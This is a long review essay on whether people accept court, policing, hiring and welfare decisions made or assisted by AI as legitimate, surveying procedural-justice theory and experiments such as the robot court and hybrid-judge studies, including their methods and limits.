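# Whether people accept decisions by AI as legitimate: evidence from courts, policing, hiring and welfare

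## What legitimacy means here and how it is measured

Governments and employers increasingly use AI, here meaning software that scores, predicts or recommends, for decisions that officials and managers used to make alone. Judges consult risk scores before they set bail, police forces use crime forecasts to plan patrols, firms screen job applicants by algorithm, and welfare offices refuse or stop payments based on automated checks. Over roughly the past decade, psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have studied whether the people affected see such decisions as fair and rightful. They took most of their ideas from older research on human judges and police officers.

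Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit and gets a letter of refusal. An official may have read her file and turned her down. An AI system may have scored the file and sent the letter without anyone looking at it. Or the AI may have recommended refusal and an official, who had the final say, agreed, which makes it a *hybrid decision*. In all three cases she gets the same letter and no benefit. What would make her accept the decision?

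A woman who doesn't appeal when a welfare office refuses her a payment might think that the office applied the rules correctly, or feel that somebody listened to her. She might know that a tribunal can reverse the refusal if it is wrong. She might also just be tired, or afraid that a complaint will cost her the payments she still has. The fact that she didn't appeal doesn't show which of these is true.

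### Legitimacy and its neighbours

*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that they ought to accept its decisions. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the decision-maker really is entitled to decide, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief in its legitimacy. There are many rival tests of normative legitimacy. Under Joseph Raz's, an authority is legitimate if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by working things out for themselves. The test doesn't require a human, so an accurate enough AI might pass it even if everyone loathed it. Conversely, every claimant might believe that a charming official was entitled to refuse their claims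 when the official had no legal power to do so. People are also sometimes right to see an institution as illegitimate. The philosopher Tommie Shelby points out that oppressed minorities often deny the legitimacy of institutions because they rightly see the social order as unjust.

Surveys and experiments can measure only the belief that an institution is legitimate. *Norms, Normativity and the Legitimacy of Justice Institutions* (Jackson, 2018) reviews such work on police and law around the world and splits this belief into two parts: people think the institution has a right to its power, and they feel a duty to obey it. They feel this duty because of who gave the order, whatever the order requires. The woman claiming benefits would hold this belief if she thought the office was the proper body to decide and that she ought to go along with the refusal even if she suspected it was mistaken.

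Legitimacy is different from trust. A person may think an office is fully entitled to decide her case and still not trust it to read her medical notes. Researchers often blur the two. Jackson cites a comparison of African countries that defined police legitimacy as willingness to defer to the police but measured it with a single question about trust. According to Jackson, scholars mostly agree on what legitimacy means but disagree about how to measure it.

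People can accept a decision as legitimate without liking the result. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) uses a distinction from the psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind between outcome favourability (did I win?), outcome fairness (did I get what I deserved?) and *procedural fairness* (was the decision reached fairly, whatever the result?). Losing makes people less satisfied, but those who lose through a process they consider fair tend not to hold the loss against the judge or the law.

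Compliance is the hardest to separate from legitimacy, since a person can obey out of fear. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, describes a California study in which Tyler and Yuen Huo measured both acceptance and compliance after people's encounters with police and courts. Trust in the authority's motives predicted acceptance with a coefficient of 0.46 (zero would mean no link), fair treatment with 0.32, and the fairness of the outcome with only 0.09. For compliance, the three coefficients were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. Tyler and Huo attributed the weaker links with compliance to the threat of force, which can make people obey whatever they think.

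Most studies of AI decisions measure neither. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, collected 39 studies and found that seven relied on a single question like "how fair was this decision?", while sixteen adapted scales written for human decision-makers. Only a few asked what people do once they feel an algorithm has treated them unfairly. No validated scale for algorithms existed then, but *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) has since introduced a questionnaire for the purpose. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) did measure perceived legitimacy, using survey experiments about child protection in Finland with 842 top-level administrators and 3,245 citizens. Making the algorithm transparent and leaving a human discretion over the decision both increased perceived legitimacy,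 but more among administrators than citizens, so the people who run these systems may overestimate how much such safeguards reassure everyone else.

There is an old dispute about how well fairness ratings predict acceptance, and MacCoun goes through the arithmetic. In American survey data from 1987, the political scientist James Gibson found a correlation of 0.42 between procedural fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and 0.05 between fairness and acceptance, the last too small to tell from zero. Gibson took this as evidence against Tyler's theory. Tyler and a colleague replied that if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the expected correlation is 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06, which is nearly what Gibson found. That makes the result consistent with the theory, but on these numbers a big change in rated fairness goes with a tiny change in acceptance.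 The link looks much stronger among people with a case of their own. In court-ordered arbitration in nine US states, litigants' view of the procedure predicted whether they accepted the award (0.47) better than the size of the award did (0.20).

### Why people care about procedure

The ideas behind the fairness scales come from procedural justice research, which John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a legal scholar, began in the 1970s. They asked American students to imagine disputes and ways of settling them, described without words like "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought it fairest for each side to put its own case to a third party, who then decides. Under this procedure, disputants give up *decision control*, power over the result, but keep *process control*, power over the evidence and arguments the decider hears. Later writers usually call process control *voice*.

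In 1980, Gerald Leventhal added consistency and correctability, the possibility of reversing a wrong decision, to the list. Lind and Tyler stressed neutrality, trustworthy motives and respect. Tyler's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* sorts most of these into two groups. Voice and neutrality concern how the authority decides, while trust and respect concern how it treats people. For the benefit claim, the questions are whether the claimant could explain that her condition comes and goes, whether a neighbour with the same file would get the same answer, whether anyone was trying to get it right, and whether they treated her as a citizen or as a suspect.

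People will give up time and money to be heard. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to clear a backlog of car-accident suits by sending them to quick, informal and non-binding arbitration. MacCoun and colleagues found that cases then took longer than before. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, because litigants who would otherwise have settled now chose the hearing. Their most common reason was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning or saving costs.

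There are two explanations of why procedure should matter so much, and they come apart when an AI decides.

Thibaut and Walker thought that people want voice because it leads to better results. On this error-correction explanation, a procedure is worth having for the mistakes it prevents or reverses. Lind and Tyler argued that people also learn from a procedure where they stand in the group, which we can call the standing explanation. Whatever the verdict, someone who gets a hearing learns that the group regards her as a full member, and someone whom officials brush off learns the opposite.

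In research on human authorities, the standing explanation has done better. Voice raises ratings of fairness even when it comes too late to change the decision, which is hard to explain if people care only about results. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy* compares the explanations more directly. People valued fair procedure partly because they saw it as a way to reach the truth and just punishment, but its strongest effect on the courts' legitimacy was direct, and came mostly from whether people thought judges were trustworthy and concerned about them. But when the psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague told participants that independent evidence showed a defendant was innocent, they judged a conviction unfair however proper the trial had been. So procedure may matter less when an error is obvious than when nobody can be sure of the right answer.

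If error correction is what matters, the woman has no reason to object to an AI as such replacing the official. She should prefer whichever makes fewer mistakes, and she should value a right of appeal more when the system errs often and hardly at all when it almost never errs. If standing matters, a lower error rate won't make up for the lack of anyone who listened, and she should value an appeal about equally whether the system is good or bad. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested these predictions on American job seekers and found that they did not value an appeal more as errors rose.

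The explanation based on standing does not always favour human decision-makers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) observe in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* that people could see an algorithm as neutral and free of personal bias, but also feel that it denies them dignity by treating them as a data point. In a German and American experiment reviewed by Starke and colleagues, participants rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for personableness. Someone who expects contempt from officials may reasonably care more about consistency.

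MacCoun worries that if people accept decisions because they were treated politely, an authority can use politeness to get them to accept bad decisions. Authorities that use AI may be tempted to engage in *human-washing*, which is using a nominal human reviewer to make a flawed automated process look acceptable. Under genuine *human oversight*, a person can check, change or overturn what an AI system decides. Claimants often cannot tell which of the two they got.

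### Four ways of finding out

The most common experiment in this field is the *vignette experiment*, a survey in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a short story and ask them to rate it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach wrote stories about predictive policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees to towns. In different versions, a human decides alone, a human weighs an algorithm's assessment as extra information, a human mostly follows the algorithm, or the algorithm decides. Each participant judged only one of these four arrangements, so apart from chance, any difference in average ratings comes from the arrangement. If a refusal by an official scores 5.0 out of 7 for fairness and the same refusal by an AI scores 4.2, the difference of 0.8 is the *human–AI fairness gap*.

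Most experiments on AI judges also work this way. They are cheap and isolate causes well, but the reader has nothing at stake. MacCoun describes the general problem with asking people about fairness as "talk is cheap". Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants also did not know how any particular case had ended, whereas a claimant who has been refused knows the outcome and little else.

A *conjoint experiment* is a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. Wang and colleagues showed job seekers two hiring systems side by side, each described by six features, and asked which one they would prefer to be evaluated by.

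A smaller, invented example shows how the sums work. Suppose 1,000 benefit claimants each see one pair of systems. The systems differ in the share of valid claims they refuse (10% or 30%) and in whether a claimant can appeal to an official. That makes four systems, each appearing about 500 times. The table gives the share of each system's appearances in which claimants chose it, for two imaginary sets of results.

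| System | Results A | Results B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong refusals, no appeal | 46% | 51% |
| 10% wrong refusals, appeal | 66% | 61% |
| 30% wrong refusals, no appeal | 34% | 29% |
| 30% wrong refusals, appeal | 54% | 59% |

In results A, people chose systems with an appeal 60% of the time (the average of 66 and 54) and systems without one 40% of the time. The 20-point difference is the *average marginal component effect* of the appeal, which is how much the appeal changes a system's chance of being chosen, averaged over the system's other features. Results B give the same 20 points, and in both sets of results the error rate lowers a system's chance of being chosen by 12 points. But in A the appeal adds 20 points whether the system is good or bad, while in B it adds 10 points to the good system and 30 to the bad one. The averages don't show this difference, which matters because A fits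 the standing explanation and B fits error correction.

The average also doesn't show how many people prefer a feature. If 30% of people always pick the system with an appeal, and the other 70% pick it 45% of the time when nothing else differs, it wins 61.5% of the choices even though most people slightly prefer a system without one. People are also only stating a choice between two columns on a screen, which may not match how they would respond to a real decision.

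*Incentivised choice experiments* address that last problem by attaching money to the answer. *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*, published by Neuroscience News, describes an experiment by a team from Portsmouth and one of Germany's Max Planck institutes. Pairs of people earned money in tasks, and a human or an AI could then redistribute the earnings between them. Most participants wanted the AI to do it, but afterwards they rated its decisions as less fair than a human's and were less satisfied with them. The researchers would have reached opposite conclusions if they had collected only the choices or only the ratings. The sums in such games are small, and no participant's livelihood depends on them.

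Legitimacy is also distinct from *algorithm aversion*, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Someone can prefer a human forecaster without denying the algorithm's right to decide.

The most convincing design is the *natural field experiment*, a randomised trial in a real setting whose participants do not know they are being studied. A welfare office could send half of its new claims to officials and half to an AI, tell each claimant which had decided, and count the appeals. MacCoun describes a common trade-off in this research, in which laboratory studies give up realism to be sure about causes and field studies do the opposite. A randomised field trial largely avoids this trade-off, but few offices will want to assign decisions about people's income at random. The results can also be ambiguous. If the AI's decisions draw no more appeals than the officials'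 do, claimants may accept them or may have given up.

In any study design, it matters whether researchers ask the *decision subject*, who is the person a decision is about, or an observer, who judges it from outside. Wang and colleagues note that the main conjoint evidence on human and algorithmic deciders comes from observers, and that people react differently when the decision targets them. Self-interest is part of the reason. Two of the studies in Starke and colleagues' review found that people think an algorithm is fairer when it decides in their favour, though in one of them this held only for less educated people, while better educated people gave similar ratings whatever the outcome. Observers' opinions still matter because taxpayers and voters decide whether a welfare office may use such a system at all, but they are weak evidence of how a refusal feels to the person who gets it.

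### What the reviews found

Fourteen of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues collected compared human with algorithmic decisions, with mixed results. In one survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to make the fairer decision and 33% a human. In other experiments participants thought human decisions were fairer, chiefly because they believed algorithms ignore context and anything hard to put into numbers. The kind of task explains some of this difference. Min Kyung Lee found that people considered humans and algorithms equally fair at mechanical tasks, but humans fairer at tasks that seem to need human judgement. Rosanna Nagtegaal found that people rated algorithms higher on simple decisions and humans higher on complex ones. The effect of high stakes is less clear, since participants in another study in the review rated algorithms higher on consequential decisions in health and justice.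 At least 23 of the 39 studies used American participants.

Newer reviews draw on more evidence. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that algorithmic decisions at work are associated with lower ratings of fairness, trust and employer attractiveness. The size of the difference depended on the type of interaction and on how much the algorithm decided. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) covered 251 publications on public attitudes to AI in general, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments. People were more favourable where AI seemed to add to what humans can do, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seemed to replace judgement or threaten rights, as in surveillance.

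## AI judges compared with human judges

In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested that people might find the law more impartial if computers took over much of judges' work. He reasoned that a computer would give the same result on the same facts whatever the litigant's race or wealth, unless someone had programmed it to be biased. In experiments since then, people have mostly rated AI judges as less fair than human ones. A 2024 study of Americans by Kim and Peng, reviewed by Biały and colleagues, found that people thought AI judges riskier and less acceptable than human judges, though members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than others did.

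In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia used two vignette experiments to measure the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, and looked for ways to close it.

### The robot court experiments

For the first experiment, in September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,710 people that matched the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Each person read one story in which a 25-year-old named John Smith loses his case. In the refund story, he seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and arbitration goes against him. In the bail story, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he has to stay in jail until his trial. In the sentencing story, he robs a bank, a teller dies of a heart attack, and he pleads guilty to manslaughter and gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

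The researchers also randomly varied three other things. The decider was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly accurate. John either had a hearing or didn't. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning was either *interpretable*, meaning it followed a flowchart and anyone could work out how much each factor counted, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

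On average, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.31. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. Its results were similar. The gap was 0.58 points, a hearing raised ratings by 0.29, and interpretability raised them by 0.30.

A gap of 0.58 is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person, so many participants rated the algorithm higher than others rated the judge. The type of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the first experiment, the human who refused John a refund scored about 3.6, while the algorithm that sentenced him to fifteen years in prison scored about 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may think public courts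 are fairer than private arbitration.

They call their remedy *algorithmic offsetting*, making up for the gap by adding hearings and interpretable decisions to AI proceedings. The two gains add up to about 0.58, the size of the gap, and participants in the second experiment rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. But human judges can also hold hearings and explain their decisions, and their ratings rise at least as much when they do. In the second experiment, a hearing added 0.36 for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap therefore remains if a court gives everyone a hearing, whoever decides. Offsetting helps when human hearings cost too much and the realistic alternative to an AI hearing is a human who only reads the file.

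Even so, it's surprising that a hearing before a machine helped at all, since one might expect people to see it as pointless.

Chen and colleagues thought the gap might be wider for sentencing, which involves blame, than for a refund dispute over a smudged lens. The gap was 0.35 for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. These differences are within the range of chance, so they report no evidence that the gap depends on the type of case. But with only about 550 people per story, the experiment could easily have missed a gap that was twice as wide for sentencing as for refunds. I would not use this result to argue that people accept AI sentencing as readily as AI arbitration.

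### Do beliefs about accuracy explain the gap?

After rating fairness, participants also judged how often the decider would be correct (from 0 to 100), whether it considered all the relevant facts (thoroughness), whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt that he had a good opportunity to make his case (voice). From these answers, Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the second experiment, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for 2%. They concluded that the gap owes more to "hard" factors, such as accuracy, than to "soft" and distinctively human ones. If that is right, people could come to see AI judges as equally fair once they believed that AI judges made fewer mistakes.

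The study uses causal mediation analysis to split the gap in fairness ratings between judges and algorithms into two parts. For accuracy, the first part is how much a participant's rating would change if the decider stayed the same but her belief about its accuracy changed from what she would believe about a judge to what she would believe about an algorithm. The second is how much her rating would change if the decider changed but that belief stayed the same. The estimates are 0.17 for the first part and 0.42 for the second, for a total gap of 0.59.

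Nobody can observe either part directly. Each participant read one story, and the researchers randomised the decider but not the beliefs. To draw a causal conclusion, they had to assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, which could affect both, and acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption. It could easily be false. For example, someone who dislikes computers may rate the algorithm lower on every question, and it would then look as though her doubts about accuracy had made her think the procedure unfair.

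The order of the questions makes this worse. Participants rated fairness before accuracy, so someone who had just called the procedure unfair might have lowered their estimate of its accuracy to match.

The low figure for voice is also hard to interpret. Every participant read whether John got a chance to speak, and this didn't depend on whether a judge or an algorithm made the decision. Beliefs about voice therefore could differ little between the two, and so could explain little of the gap. The randomised hearings are better evidence on whether people care about being heard, and they raised ratings for both the judge and the algorithm.

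Thoroughness is not clearly a "hard" factor either. A participant who doubted that an algorithm could grasp how desperate John was might well answer that it hadn't considered all the facts. In an experiment with 264 people, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*) found that participants rated AI judges lower on procedure and on interactional fairness, which is about how a decision-maker treats people. So people still have the softer complaints, but this doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because these complaints need not be what causes the gap.

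In the survey, people who thought AI judges inaccurate also tended to think them unfair, so doubts about accuracy are a plausible cause. A better test would randomise those beliefs, for example by telling half the participants that the algorithm is right in 95% of cases and the other half 70%. Experiments on pretrial release have come closer by letting people choose a decision-maker whose results they know.

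If accuracy is the cause, researchers still have to show that AI judges are accurate. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model applied precedent correctly and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which is legally irrelevant, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. Whether this makes the model the better judge depends on whether judges should ever bend the law for someone who deserves pity.

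Sentencing is even harder to evaluate because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as a stand-in and found that every model tested was closer to that average than the judges themselves were. This is good evidence of consistency, but if judges as a group are too harsh on some kind of defendant, a model that matches their average will be too harsh as well.

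### Reasons in refusal letters

Chen and colleagues told people that a decision was interpretable but never showed them an explanation of it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, put the explanation in the official letter about the decision. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each read about an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne who wants to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a graduate applying for a master's degree in psychology. Each letter either carried a human signature or opened with a statement that the decision was entirely automated.

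The letters also differed in their reasons. In the daycare case, some gave no reasons, and some mentioned only the "applicable regulations", which Henning and Langenbach treat as a placebo. Others gave the general rule that places depend on capacity, distance from home and the date of admission. The most specific letters added a sentence about the mother's own application, giving either a cause (the centres she chose were full) or a counterfactual (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away). Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

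| Reasons in the letter | Gain when an official decided | Gain when the decision was automated | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.6 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| General rule | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Rule and cause | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Reasons about the person's own case helped the automated letters more than the signed ones, so the gap shrank by about two thirds even though both kinds of letter gave the same reasons. This result favours automated decisions more than the robot court experiments did, where the gap closed only if the human did less than the AI. Readers may assume that an official who signs a letter has looked at the file, but want evidence that a machine has. That would fit with Chen and colleagues' finding that thoroughness matters. It would also fit with the idea that people want a sign that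 they count, which an answer about their own case gives them.

The results varied by case. With specific reasons, the gap fell below 0.1 for the university place and to about 0.2 for the asylum seeker, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For daycare, it was still 0.26 with a cause and 0.36 with a counterfactual. In the university case, when an official had signed the letter, people rated the empty reference to regulations as highly as the specific reasons, so reasons can sometimes make a decision seem fairer even when they give no information.

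Henning and Langenbach wrote the letters themselves, so the explanations were true by design. Explanations of a complex machine learning system are often approximations worked out afterwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a court could use the remedies they propose to mislead people, by holding long hearings that change nothing or giving soothing but false explanations. They add that honest explanations have a drawback too, because people can game a rule once they understand it. For example, drivers who knew that an AI judge fined owners of flashy cars more heavily could repaint their cars and keep speeding.

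### Punishment by AI

Courts also punish people partly to deter others. *Perceptions of Justice* (Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi, 2024) tested whether people expect an AI's sentences to deter others better than a judge's. Students on an environmental economics course recruited 209 people, including friends, relatives and fellow students. Some read about a person who got two hours of community service for refusing to pick up a dog's waste, and others about someone who got a year in prison for setting fire to dry grass and burning ten hectares of old forest. The sentence came from either a judge or an AI program, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how well it would discourage others from the offence.

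For dog waste, the AI's sentence scored 5.1 and the judge's 3.8, even though the sentences were identical. For the fire, the AI scored 3.9 and the judge 4.4, a difference that may be due to chance. People rated the AI and the judge as about equally fair, so perceived fairness does not seem to explain the dog-waste result. Grolleau and colleagues suggest that people want consistency for minor, routine offences, but for arson want a judge who can weigh motives and express society's condemnation. They also point out that people may think hardly any arsonists would be influenced by who passes sentence. They acknowledge that they tested none of these explanations.

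The experiment was small, with 44 to 65 people in each group, and the groups were not well matched. In the fire scenario, the average age was 43 among people who read about the AI and 30 among those who read about the judge. The dog result held after adjusting for age, gender, education and income. A bigger limitation is that participants were guessing how other people would behave. Even if they guessed right, deterrence works through fear, so a penalty can deter more people without anyone thinking it more legitimate.

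Participants in *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) faced penalties for breaking a rule themselves. They played twenty rounds in groups of five that changed each round. Four members received 200 points each and could put any number of them into a shared project, which paid every contributor half of the total. Anyone who put in less than 200 had to accept a penalty, and could choose whether the computer or the fifth member, an outside observer, would impose it. One randomly chosen round was paid out at 3.7 cents a point.

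In one version, a table fixed the penalty, so someone who had put in 100 points lost 95 whether the computer or the observer imposed the penalty. In another, the penalty for the same offence could be 95 or 150 points. The computer picked between them at random, while the observer could choose. In a third, participants didn't know what the penalty would be.

Rule-breakers preferred the computer to the human observer when the penalty was uncertain and they had broken the rule badly. Perhaps people who had just kept most of the points expected little sympathy from a person. People rated the punishments as about equally fair whoever imposed them, except that they thought a mild penalty was fairer when it came from an observer who could have chosen the harsh one than when it came from the computer. They seem to have given the observer credit for mercy, whereas the computer set the penalty at random.

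This is closer to a real case than John Smith's, because the people giving the ratings had lost money. But they rated only the punisher they had picked, so the comparison is between people who wanted a computer and people who wanted a human. Defendants in court usually get no such choice. The sums were also only a few euros, and a computer that follows a table or tosses a coin is very different from an AI system that weighs evidence.

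### Whether people are owed a human judge

These ratings cannot settle one objection to AI judges. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication is special because the person affected takes part in it, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, a hearing before it is a hearing only in name, however people rate it. Another legal philosopher, Jeremy Waldron, argues that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. A different version of the objection concerns accountability. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight in the European Union's AI Act, includes the argument that humans should stay involved because AI systems have no legal liability.

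These are claims about normative legitimacy, so Fuller's objection would be just as strong if every participant had given the AI judge a 7. Offsetting would then look worse, because it would lead people to accept something they ought to refuse.

But the objection depends on facts about machines and institutions. In 2022 Chen and colleagues could still cite reading systems whose accuracy fell from over 75% to 7% when researchers added distracting sentences to a text. Language models can now follow a legal argument, as GPT-4o did in the war crimes appeal, so anyone who says they don't respond to reasons has to mean more than that they get confused. Without a human judge, accountability is easier to provide than respect, since someone can answer for a decision they didn't make. A state could make a ministry liable for its AI's rulings, much as employers are liable for their staff. The ministry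 might pay John compensation, but nobody there would have listened to him.

Peluso Lopes examines the common counterargument that human judges are biased and their minds are opaque too, so a machine might do better. A defendant who gets a longer sentence because of a judge's prejudice hasn't been treated with much respect either, which is a good reason to compare AI judges with real judges instead of ideal ones. But it doesn't follow that a person wronged by a judge would be better served by having no human judge.

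Those who think ratings matter anyway point to compliance. People obey the law partly because they think it fair, so Chen and colleagues warn that a government that saves money with AI judges might find that more people break the law. This gives officials a reason to care about the gap whatever they think of Fuller. But it gives defendants limited protection, because the compliance argument against AI judges would no longer apply if better letters and cheap hearings closed the gap, while the argument from dignity still would.

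None of these experiments tested how people respond to real rulings. Chen and colleagues asked for ratings, and Grolleau and colleagues asked for guesses about other people. In the Californian research on human police and courts, fair treatment was linked to people's acceptance of decisions but hardly at all to compliance. If the same holds for AI judges, a half-point difference on a fairness scale may affect whether people appeal or feel wronged more than whether they obey. This has yet to be measured in a real court. Most courts that use AI have it advise a judge, and Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that when a human keeps the final say, the gap disappears for white and conservative participants but only narrows for Black liberals.

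## Human judges who consult an algorithm

A judge who gets a recommendation from an algorithm can work through the whole file and treat the recommendation as a second opinion, or she can glance at the recommendation and sign. The defendant receives a ruling in the judge's name in both cases.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, who ran the robot court experiments, worked with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach to test whether this difference affects how fair people think a court is. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each participant read about one kind of court. In the robot court, an algorithm decided without human review. In the human court, a judge decided without an algorithm. In the hybrid court, a judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. Some participants who read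 about a human or hybrid court were told that the judge reviewed the case thoroughly, and others that the review was brief.

People again rated the robot court as less fair than the human court. They rated the hybrid court as fair as the human one, even when the judge's review was brief. In the 2022 study, offsetting the gap took both a hearing and an interpretable decision.

Other experiments found similar results, but they are weaker evidence. Demir and colleagues found that their 264 participants viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones. If they divided participants equally among the human, AI and hybrid judges, each group had 88 people. With groups that small, researchers would have roughly a four in ten chance of missing a gap of a third of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the robot court gap. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2018 experiment by Simmons in which 600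 people rated bail decisions as equally fair whether or not a computer program helped the judge.

### The human-washing argument

Chen and colleagues warn that their result implies that public opinion gives a court no reason to pay for careful review of an algorithm's bail decisions. Replacing the judges with the algorithm would save money, but people would think the procedure less fair. Keeping the judges and having them work through every file would satisfy people but save nothing. Keeping them but allowing only a minute per file would satisfy people just as well and save most of the money.

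Defendants have a reason to want a judge who rereads the file. Suppose the algorithm wrongly recommends jail for 100 of every 1,000 defendants, and that judges who reread each file catch 60 of these mistakes while judges who skim catch 5. On these invented figures, skimming leaves 95 people wrongly in jail instead of 40, yet the public thinks the court is equally fair in both cases. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of human-washing.

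The experiments support only part of this argument. Chen and colleagues measured how people rate a brief review but did not measure how many mistakes such a review catches. They describe human-washing as a risk that follows from the ratings.

How bad human-washing would be also depends on the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which recommendations from the PSA, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, misclassified more people than judges did on their own and wrongly flagged more people as likely to reoffend. It also describes a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm made better release decisions than judges and reduced racial disparities. If a court has an algorithm like Kleinberg's, a judge who approves its recommendations after a quick look might do less harm than one who reads everything and overrides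 good recommendations along with bad ones, though people would still be wrong to believe that a judge had thought about their case.

One could also defend the participants. Perhaps they care who has the power to decide and who must answer for the result, and a judge has the same power and responsibility whether they spend a minute or an hour on a file. That would explain why the length of the review made no difference. But that responsibility means little if the judge doesn't know enough about the case to see that the algorithm got it wrong.

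*Algorithms in the court* cites Kim and Phillips's argument that a robot would have to earn its legitimacy by showing that it can decide fairly. In a hybrid court, where a human judge consults an algorithm, the algorithm can be used without meeting that requirement, because people assess the court by its judge and nobody outside it needs to ask how good the algorithm is.

Telling people how much checking goes on may not solve the problem, because participants in the experiment who read about a brief review knew it was brief and still didn't rate the court lower. If this holds outside surveys, somebody other than the public has to insist on careful review. Leaving that to the judges may be unrealistic. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) examines what the EU's AI Act would require of judges who oversee high-risk systems and concludes that the job is too big for them to do alone.

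### An experiment in which careful review counted

In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's earlier experiment, people did care how much of the work humans did. The researchers recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each to rate the same arrangement in three settings. In the first, a police officer decides whether to order body searches of everyone in a small part of a city, based on the risk of violent assaults there. In the second, a school board estimates which applicants will graduate. In the third, an immigration officer works out where a refugee is most likely to find a job.

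The study compared a human alone, an algorithm alone and two combinations of them. Under *high involvement*, the algorithm gives its assessment and the official also analyses every case in depth. Under *low involvement*, the decision usually rests on the algorithm alone and the official analyses only some cases, but can overrule the algorithm in any case. The table gives average fairness ratings from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

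| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Hybrid, high involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Hybrid, low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Across the three settings, people rated the high-involvement hybrid as the fairest, 0.36 points above the low-involvement hybrid and 0.31 above the human alone. They rated the low-involvement hybrid about the same as the human alone. Even the largest of these differences is modest, at less than a quarter of the standard deviation in ratings (about 1.55 points).

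The results also differed by setting. In policing, people rated the officer as low on fairness as the algorithm, so there was no gap to close. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this may reflect a loss of trust in the police after cases like the murder of George Floyd in 2020. For school admissions, people rated low involvement 0.29 points below a human board, a statistically significant difference.

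Participants thought that high involvement gave the most accurate assessments (5.20 out of 7), followed by low involvement (5.01), the human alone (4.90) and the algorithm alone (4.83). They found high involvement fairer than a human alone partly because they expected fewer mistakes. But beliefs about accuracy didn't explain their dislike of full automation, since they thought the algorithm about as accurate as the human and still rated it less fair. In the robot court experiments, by contrast, such beliefs seemed to explain part of the gap.

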